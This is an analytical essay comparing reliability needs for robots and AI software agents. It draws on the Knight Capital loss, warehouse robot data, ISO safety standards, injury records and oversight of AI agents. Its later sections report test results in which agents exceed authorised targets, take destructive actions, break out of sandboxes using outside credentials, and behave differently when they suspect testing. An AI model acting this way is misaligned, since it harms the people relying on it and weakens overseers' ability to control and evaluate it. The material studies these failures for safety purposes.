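On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept running through about 45 minutes of mistaken trading. The SEC, the US markets regulator, explains the cause in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

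1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
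4. On August 1, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough.

The system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It could close these positions with more trades, but its own orders had already moved the prices.

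Returning to an earlier version of software helps only if that version is safe under current conditions. Knight's staff made things worse when they tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders still carried a flag that the new code used for a different purpose, and in the old code that flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight also had warnings. Its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior employees noticed the unusual positions at the opening, but the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect the system, so it kept trading while they looked for the cause. Disconnecting it wouldn't have cancelled the trades already made, but it would have prevented more of them, and losses averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading. The SEC concluded that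 a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

The Knight and CrowdStrike failures show how far a fault can spread before people stop it. Neither Knight's router nor CrowdStrike's update was an AI agent, so these cases don't show how often an agent would cause such a loss, but an agent with the same access could cause the same damage. A fleet of robots can also receive one bad update, though the number of robots limits the damage.

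### Whether such events are too rare to matter

Defenders of a lower standard for software can reply that these events are famous because they are exceptional. Programs fail all the time, and most failures delay somebody by a few minutes. A handful of disasters among countless harmless errors may be weak evidence of how serious the next error will be.

The reply is correct about the typical error, but rare losses can still dominate the average, as with the dish-washing robot that scalds a child. Suppose an ordinary software error costs $50 to fix. If a $460 million loss happened once in a million errors, it would add $460 to the average cost of an error, more than nine times the cost of an ordinary one. If it happened once in a billion, it would add 46 cents, and most companies could ignore it. Nobody counts harmless errors reliably enough to say which rate is closer to the truth, and the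 rate probably differs greatly between a trading system and a photo app.

Large losses can also follow smaller ones that a company didn't take seriously enough. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery with artificial data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that it didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

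The reply is strongest for software with little power to do harm, such as an agent that only drafts text for its user. Knight could lose $460 million in 45 minutes because its system had direct access to the market and no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. How reliable an agent must be depends on what a failure can affect, as it does for a robot that carries both towels and boiling water. Karpathy's argument therefore applies to agents that control payments, private records or widely used code, and much less to other agents.

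The size of a financial loss can also overstate the harm, because someone else may gain the money, whereas nobody gains what a patient loses when a robot breaks their hip. The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones, so part of what Knight lost went to other people. Citibank's $500 million was in the lenders' accounts throughout the dispute.

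## Whether injury explains the robots' reliability burden

People who want a stricter reliability standard for robots than for software usually cite injuries, such as a broken hip. If injury is the main reason, robots that can't reach anyone should be useful even when they fail fairly often. For example, a factory owner could fence off a robot arm and accept that it fails one time in ten. If the owner still needs high reliability, the reason must be something else, such as lost production, broken goods or the wages of whoever cleans up.

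### Robots that work away from people

More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). The risk of injury hasn't kept robots out of workplaces that can separate them from people. But the number is weak evidence of how much failure their owners tolerate, because a traditional factory robot encounters few surprises. A welding arm repeats one programmed movement, and the factory delivers each car body to the same spot. Engineers removed most of the situations in which the arm could fail, largely to keep the production line moving.

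Warehouse picking arms are a better test because they have to grasp objects of many shapes. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) describes software that adjusts an arm's grip on a package and chooses which suction cups to use. The paper reports that the software cut failures by 20% compared with an older method, over more than 2 million picks in test cells that resemble Amazon's package-handling robots. If the older method had failed on 5% of picks, for example, the new one would have failed on 4%, which is 20,000 fewer failures in 2 million picks. The gain was worth the work even though a missed package rarely hurts anyone.

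*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains what such failures cost in a warehouse:

| What goes wrong | What follows |
|---|---|
| The item stays in its container, undamaged | The robot tries again |
| The item falls on the floor | A person may have to remove it, and it may get in the way of other robots |
| The robot picks up several items at once | Later steps in the warehouse go wrong |
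| The robot damages the item | Someone has to remove and replace it |

*Stow* (2025) describes a robot that packs items into fabric shelves in a large online retailer's warehouse. Human observers classified each of 100,000 attempts as a success, a harmless failure, a dropped item or damage. The robot succeeded more often when it placed an item in free space than when it had to push other items aside.

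A robot's success rate can also be lower for whole jobs than for individual items. A shelf-stocking robot in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) handled 724 items in 70 jobs and succeeded with over 98% of the items, but it completed only about 87% of the jobs correctly, because each job had about ten items and a single mistake made it a failure. Still, only one of the nine failed jobs needed a person's help, after the robot lost sight of a visual marker it used to navigate. In the other eight, the robot finished with some items missing or slightly out of place.

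One humanoid has also worked in a factory at modest reliability. In a trial at a Siemens plant in Germany, it moved containers on its own for more than eight hours, at about 60 an hour, and completed over 90% of its tasks, according to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). The trial doesn't show that a factory would pay for a robot that fails that often.

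Small household robots come closest to passing the test. When a robot vacuum gets stuck under a sofa, its owner can free it in a minute, and people have bought millions of them anyway. Good public figures on how often they get stuck are hard to find, so the main evidence is their popularity. Incomplete work is also unusually acceptable in their job, since a vacuum that misses a corner has still cleaned the rest of the floor. Some small household robots can also injure people, such as robot lawnmowers, which have blades.

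### What a missed pick costs

Suppose an arm behind a fence makes 600 picks an hour, and a person needs one minute to clear each failure. If s is the success rate, the arm takes up this share of one worker's time:

600 × (1 − s) / 60 = 10 × (1 − s)

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Workers needed per arm | Arms one worker can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 99% | 6 | 0.1 | 10 |
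| 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.01 | 100 |

The arm in this example can't injure anyone, but its owner still has a strong reason to want 99% reliability rather than 95%. At 90%, the arm would need a full-time attendant.

The table's figures are for an arm that keeps working while the person clears the fault. If the arm has to wait, each failure takes as much time as ten picks. The arm then attempts 400 picks an hour at 95% success, compared with about 545 at 99% and 594 at 99.9%. Any packing line that depends on the arm slows down too.

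The number of interventions matters more to the owner than the number of failed picks. If the 95% arm can clear nine in ten of its failures by trying again, it needs only a twentieth of a worker. That is half of what a 99% arm needs if it requires help every time it fails, which supports Levine's point about robots that can correct their own mistakes.

Damaged goods can raise the reliability requirement further. Suppose each successful pick is worth 5 cents and each failure takes a minute of labour, which costs 40 cents. By the break-even formula, the arm can fail on about 11% of picks before it loses money. If one failure in ten also ruins a $20 item, the average failure costs $2.40, and the limit falls to about 2%.

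But saving labour doesn't by itself justify extreme reliability. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would save about half a minute of work an hour, so few owners would pay much for it. A requirement of one failure in a million makes sense only if a failure can cost much more than a minute's work.

### How factories separate safety from performance

Factories usually try to prevent injuries by adding separate safety functions rather than by making the robot better at its task. The simplest arrangement is a fence with a switch on the gate. When someone opens the gate, the switch triggers a protective stop, which halts the dangerous movement.

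ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) limits the standard's scope to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. The new edition also incorporates earlier guidance on letting people and robots share a space, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes three ways to do this.

With hand-guided control, a person steers the robot directly. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before they can reach it. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot must therefore begin stopping while the person is more than 0.8 metres away, with extra distance for its own movement and for measurement errors.

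Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but keeps the contact too gentle to injure them. The standard distinguishes a body part that the robot pushes aside from one that it traps against something, because a trapped hand can't move away. It also sets separate limits for force and pressure. Force limits matter mainly for broad contact, such as a padded arm against a shoulder, and pressure limits for sharp or narrow edges. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 0.1 newtons per square millimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, and a thousand times that when concentrated on a single square millimetre.

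The safety functions must themselves be very reliable. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades them by performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a fault that would prevent the safety function from working when needed.

| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Typical use under ISO 10218:2025 |
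|---|---|---|
| b | 3 to 10 in a million | Controls of robots too weak to be a significant hazard |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | Emergency stop |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | Protective stop, and the function that limits a robot to 250 millimetres a second |

According to IBF Solutions, these levels are defaults, and a designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. The 2011 edition generally required level d, even for small, weak robots.

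A maker can show that a stop meets such a level by calculating its failure rate from the reliability of the parts and the way they are connected, without running it for millions of hours. Engineers often use two independent channels, so that one broken switch or wire can't disable the stop. The calculation doesn't cover a worker who tapes down the gate switch, or a fence that stands too close to the robot.

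### Why a robot can fail often and still be safe

A robot arm's success rate is per task and a safety stop's failure rate is per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how many tasks the arm does in an hour. At 600 picks an hour, an arm with a 99% success rate fails six times an hour on average, which is six million times as often as a stop that fails once in a million hours. Ignoring the units would put the ratio at about 10,000. A robot that folds ten shirts an hour with the same success rate fails once in ten hours on average.

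The two figures also describe different events. A missed pick leaves the item in the box or on the floor, while a failed stop may leave the robot moving with someone beside it. Suppose workers open the gate every hour and somebody repairs the stop as soon as it fails to work. At the weakest end of level d, the stop would then fail to halt the robot about once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous use, regardless of how often the arm missed a pick.

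A fleet of 10,000 such robots running day and night would still have about 88 of these failures a year, and some of them might injure people.

Separate safety functions are especially useful for robots with learned controllers. Amir Sharif, a founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, points out in *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026) that a robot that has learned a task won't necessarily carry it out the same way every time. He therefore argues for a predictable safety system that works even when the AI misreads its surroundings. He has a commercial interest in this, but the engineering reason is sound. A switch and a relay have few ways to fail, and engineers can examine most of them, but nobody can examine everything a large neural network might do.

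Sharif also thinks fixed fences no longer suit robots that move around and change tasks. He proposes zones that grow and shrink in software as robots and people move. This would save space, but the safety function would depend on sensors finding people correctly, which is harder than detecting an open gate.

### When a safety function isn't enough

A force limit designed for a padded arm gives little protection once the robot holds a knife. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which researchers at the German Aerospace Center had a lightweight robot collide with materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. With sharp tools and no collision detection, the robot cut deep into the soft tissue. Detection helps only if the robot stops before the blade goes in far. The maker can also reduce the danger by keeping people out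 of reach or covering the blade, though a kitchen robot has to uncover it to cut vegetables.

A protective stop halts the arm but not hot soup that has already left the bowl, and a sudden stop may spill more of it. A balancing humanoid may fall when its power goes off. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). How safe it is in practice will become clear only with experience around real workers.

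Separation also fails when a robot misidentifies a person as an object it is meant to handle. In 2023, a robot in South Korea that lifted boxes of paprika onto pallets crushed a man who was checking whether it worked properly. Police believed that its sensor had misidentified him as a box, according to Asiae's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. Confusing one box with another would have been a routine picking error, but the same kind of error was fatal here because the man was within reach and nothing stopped the arm.

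In all these cases, safety depends partly on the main controller. A robot that carries soup past a child must carry it reliably to be safe, so its success rate is also a measure of safety. The same is true of a care robot that has to push hard enough to lift someone out of bed.

### What injury records show

Several countries have data on robot accidents at work. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is based on a search of a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot". *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers severe injuries in reports to the US workplace safety agency. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims from a state with a large car industry. Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*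 cites figures from Germany's accident insurer, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers South Korea.

| Place and period | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 |
| United States, 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries | 77 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 |
| Germany, 2018 | Accidents with at least three days off work | 169 |
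| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured operators | 369 |

The countries can't be ranked by these numbers, since each count uses a different definition. Most counts also lack a measure of exposure, such as the number of hours people spent near robots. Without it, a low count may mean that the robots were safe or that few people went near them.

The US deaths show how task failures can lead to injuries even when a fence separates people from the robot. At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, and in 12 of those someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. An arm that jams 30 times an hour gives people far more reasons to enter its cell than one that jams once a day, and on any visit they may forget to switch off the power. Fewer task failures can therefore prevent injuries even if the protective stop is no more reliable.

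Layne thinks the true number of deaths is higher, because the search could find only cases whose descriptions contained the search terms. The count stayed between seven and nine in each five- or six-year period, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that deaths per robot fell, but the study has no figures for robots in use in the United States.

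In Ohio, 85% of the claims involved only medical care or at most seven days off work, and half of all claims cost $532 or less. The average was much higher, at $7,718, because six cases of permanent total disability accounted for almost half of the $8.3 million total. Much of the cost therefore came from rare accidents, as in the example of the dish-washing robot that scalds a child.

Not all of these injuries came from a robot hitting someone. About a fifth were strains, for example from lifting parts, and another tenth were falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power at the time.

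Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable counts of workers. Their data also leave out the self-employed and most very large employers, many of which insure themselves.

David Brandt of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, calculated a rough accident rate for Germany by dividing the insurer's accident count by an estimate of the number of robots in use. He found 0.43 accidents per 1,000 robots in 2020, and that the rate had improved by an average of 6% to 7% a year since 2013. The 2020 rate is less than half that of the earlier household example, which was one injury per 1,000 robot-years. But the German figure leaves out minor injuries, and many factory robots work behind fences, so it doesn't show how safe a robot would be in a kitchen.

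Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. A European study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 countries from 2011 to 2019, summarised by the US think tank ITIF (2025), found that a 10% increase in the number of robots relative to workers was associated with a 2% decrease in injuries. The study counted workplace injuries in general, so it could find an overall decrease even if robots themselves injured more people.

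These records are of little use for judging humanoids because the latest ends in 2022, before companies had put many humanoids to work, and the counts don't list them separately. Individual accounts, such as Brooks's description of Digit's fall, don't make up for the missing data.

### How much of the burden is injury

For picking arms behind fences, stoppages, damaged goods and failed tasks probably explain most of the need for better performance. The recorded cost of injuries is small by comparison. The robot injury claims the study found in Ohio totalled about $415,000 in an average year. If labour costs $24 an hour, an arm that needs half of one worker's time for 4,000 hours a year adds $48,000 in labour, so nine such arms would cost more than all those claims. The claims are an undercount, and insurance payments don't measure pain or the value of a life, but the difference is large enough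 to suggest that injury isn't what makes a picking arm with 95% reliability unattractive.

Injuries cost little partly because factories have paid to reduce the risk with fences, sensors and slower movement. A robot limited to 250 millimetres a second takes eight times as long to cover a distance as one moving at 2 metres a second. The limit exists to prevent injuries, but the owner sees it as lost output. Some of the cost of preventing injuries therefore appears in company accounts as floor space, equipment and slow production.

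When robots work among people, injury sets a much stricter reliability requirement than labour does. But the main controller has to meet that requirement only where safety functions can't prevent the harm, such as burns from boiling water.

For humanoids and general household robots, the evidence can't show how much of the reliability burden comes from the risk of injury and how much from inability to do the work. A robot that completes 90% of its tasks in a factory trial would need frequent help even if it couldn't hurt anyone. Even at 99.9%, it might still be too dangerous for a home. Companies could help settle the question by publishing interventions per hour with their causes, including jams, damage, protective stops and tasks that the robot couldn't finish. They would also need to report how many of those hours the robots spent near people.

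## How often software agents act irreversibly, and who checks them

Software agents' actions are easier to count than robot accidents because every tool call passes through a computer that can record it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records to estimate how often agents built on Claude, the company's language model, take irreversible actions. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service other companies use to connect Claude to their own software. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one.

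| Claude's judgement | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action is irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| The agent has some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |

In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. Most were probably not mistakes, since an agent that emails a customer is usually doing what its owner wanted.

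The figure depends on what counts as irreversible. Some of the schemes described earlier treat an email as compensable, which would lower the share counted as irreversible. But a single call may not show whether a deleted table has a backup, so Claude may have classified some irreversible calls as reversible.

Anthropic lists several other limits. The sample covers one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, such as trades that nobody executed, and many of the riskiest calls looked like security tests. They also judged each call separately, without seeing the whole job.

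Sampling by call also gives more weight to long jobs. Suppose one agent finishes a programming job with 200 reversible file edits, and another answers a customer in five calls, of which only the last, sending an email, is irreversible. About 0.5% of the calls (1 in 205) are irreversible, but half the jobs include an irreversible call.

Nearly half the sampled calls came from software engineering. Even if none of those were irreversible, the irreversible share of all other calls would average only about 1.6%, though it could be much higher in a particular industry. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but that study covers how people use the coding agent and what the tasks are worth, so it doesn't update the 0.8% figure.

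### What 0.8% means over a long task

If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability that a task of n calls includes at least one would be

P = 1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

| Calls in the task | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

The 55% is only an illustration, because real calls aren't independent. An agent that sends meeting reminders may send thirty in a row, while a coding agent may edit files all afternoon without doing anything permanent. In 1,000 tasks of 100 calls each, a rate of 0.8% means 800 irreversible calls. Those could be spread across 800 tasks, one in each, or concentrated in eight tasks where every call is irreversible. The true share of tasks with an irreversible action could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%.

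This clustering affects how irreversible mistakes are spread across jobs, but not how many to expect. If agents get 2% of their irreversible actions wrong, 1,000 such tasks will produce about 16 mistakes on average. All 16 could come from one job, because an agent with the wrong price in its context may repeat it in every email it sends that day.

### How much people supervise

The averages don't show whether people check the irreversible actions in particular. Irreversible calls were rare enough that all of them could be among the about 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement. The 73% with apparent involvement is also an upper bound. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where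 Claude couldn't see it.

People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic has more complete data on Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions. By default, users approve each action, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and people with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

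The company concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible for code, but the experienced users in the data may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The auto-approval figures cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

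Watching also works better for reversible actions. A user who sees a bad edit can stop the agent and restore the file, but once a bad email is sent, the user can only stop the agent from sending another. Watching takes patience too, since the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Claude Code sometimes stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

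### Why agents do so much coding

Software engineering leads in the use of agents, as it probably would if companies adopted them first where mistakes were easy to correct. No other industry made up more than a few per cent of the calls. Anthropic points out that people can test code by running it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, likewise attribute the wide use of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to people reviewing the output before it takes effect.

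But coding might lead even if its mistakes were permanent. Language models have learned from the huge amount of code and discussion of code on the internet. Software engineers also built the first agents, naturally for their own work. Similarly, a shortage of training data could keep robots out of homes even if their mistakes were harmless.

A better test would compare two kinds of programming work, such as editing a copy of some code and changing a live database. Models have plenty of training text about both, and developers want help with both, but mistakes in the live database are harder to undo. If recoverability matters, the test should show that developers give agents less freedom with the database.

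Anthropic's examples give mixed evidence on whether agents work less independently when their actions are hard to undo. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent worked. Installing fixes on live web applications scored 4.8, while routine checks of a system's health, which mostly involve reading data, scored 8.0. But trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 and sending meeting reminders 7.6, although a completed trade or a sent reminder is hard to take back. The trades may have been simulated, and a wrong reminder does little harm. As in the break-even model, people may accept a permanent mistake if the loss is small.

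### Tests of destructive and unauthorised actions

Developers test whether their models avoid destructive actions, and some results have improved quickly. Most of these tests measure something slightly different from irreversibility, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident in which the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives the agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

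Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, includes two tests of destructive actions. One places the agent among simulated services, and the other uses recorded Claude Code sessions that contain a destructive action. According to *Claude Code*, a page from a third-party summary of the card, researchers had the model continue each session from that point, and another language model judged whether its new action was destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same summary, gives scores for both tests.

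A later test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent. The agent could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

| What the test counts | Earlier model | Later model |
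|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Failures among simulated services | Claude Opus 4.5: 25.0% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Destructive action when continuing a recorded session | Claude Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: about 15–25% |
| Using passwords or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The 0.8% for Mythos Preview is unrelated to the 0.8% of irreversible calls. The test percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because the tests create or select situations in which a destructive or forbidden action is tempting. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. A result of zero does not rule out a small risk, just as a few million miles without a death do not rule one out for a self-driving car.

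Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's overall behaviour slightly worse than that of the earlier Mythos Preview. It reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity showed signs of representing those actions as violations.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests on everyday tasks. The objection is weaker for the narrower question of whether an agent deletes data or sends unauthorised payments, because agents mostly do everyday tasks.

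Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis of the model's internal activity in simulated conversations. The analysis found signs in 43% of the conversations that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If awareness makes a model more careful, it will take destructive actions more often in real use than in tests.

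A safer model can also lead people to check its work less. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that Anthropic used this model more broadly than earlier ones because it was so reliable, often with more access and less human interaction. When it did fail, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. If a new model makes a tenth as many destructive mistakes as the old one, but the share of its work that nobody supervises rises from 5% to 50%, the number of unsupervised mistakes stays the same.

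### Whether agents behave the same way twice

An agent that passes a test once may fail it the next day. Rabanser and colleagues measured this in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. From these runs they calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

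They score the consistency of results on one task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, since its owner at least knows what to expect. Four successes out of five give only 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the models became much better at the tasks. Models usually handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The tests don't include the newest models, and each benchmark connected the model to its tools in only one way.

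Safety improved more. On the airline tasks, another language model checked whether the agent changed bookings without authority, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer persuade it to ignore a rule. The most recent models broke these rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds, similar to the $4,000 credit in the billing example, were the most common violation for all models.

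The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Violations of low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 20% of its tasks scores 0.95, and so does one with high-severity violations in 5%. A high-severity violation therefore counts as four times as bad as a low-severity one, but the loss it causes can be thousands of times as large. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

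### Whether reviewers can keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at a mid-sized software company when agents produced more work than people could check. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

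The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI wrote about 90% of them.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
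| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the share of pull requests with human review was also 89% in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 had none. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before. On the same scale, the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, which was slower than the growth in pull requests.

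The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as the revert rate, nevertheless stayed flat or fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that less human review does no harm, because a revert rate misses several kinds of damage:

- A fault that nobody has noticed doesn't lead to a revert. A security hole can stay in the code for years.
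- Developers often repair a fault with new code instead of restoring the old version. He and colleagues looked for extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found none, but they couldn't link fixes to particular files.
- Reverting code that overcharged customers doesn't refund them, and the revert counts the same whether the fault cost $10 or $10 million.
- Code that works may still be hard to understand and change later.

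Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the revert rate. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in January and 20 turn out to be faulty. If they revert those 20 in April, when they merge 2,000 changes, April's revert rate is about 1%, although 2% of January's changes were faulty. At the company, AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts, so there were more reverts, but they made up a smaller share of pull requests.

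This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies' experience may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by another person, and the typical rate was about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect a small number of very active people. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout the period. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review.

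Quick approval isn't necessarily careless. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, and suggested that the agents' requests may be smaller and more focused. He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

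### Checking only the irreversible actions

If irreversible actions are as rare as Anthropic's study suggests, people could check only those. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking every call would take more than 33 hours, but checking only the eight irreversible ones would take 16 minutes, so one person could supervise 30 agents in an eight-hour day.

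This works only if something can pick out the eight irreversible calls. Suppose an automatic filter finds 90% of irreversible actions but also flags 5% of harmless ones. On an average day, it would flag about seven irreversible calls and 50 harmless ones per agent. The person would need almost two hours to review them, and so could supervise only four agents. About seven in eight of the flagged calls would be harmless, so the person might start approving them without looking closely. The filter would also miss an irreversible action on most days.

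Companies can reduce false alarms by approving known safe commands in advance. According to Cursor's *Auto review*, lists of permitted commands and isolated environments cover most of the actions its coding agent takes, and a language model decides whether to allow the rest. This model can be inconsistent, as can the agent it checks. When Cursor tested the model several times on the same case, a split such as six approvals and four blocks usually meant that the company's instructions were unclear.

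### How long an action can wait

A reviewer can take hours or days to read a code change, and the main drawback is the delay. A company can allow similar time to review an email or a payment by holding it before sending it.

A supervisor has much less time to stop a moving robot arm. If the arm moves at 2 metres a second and the supervisor takes one second to notice a problem and press stop, the arm travels 2 metres in that time. Even at 250 millimetres a second, it travels 250 millimetres, enough to trap someone's hand. People can choose the robot's task and watch for repeated faults, but an automatic safety function has to prevent collisions.

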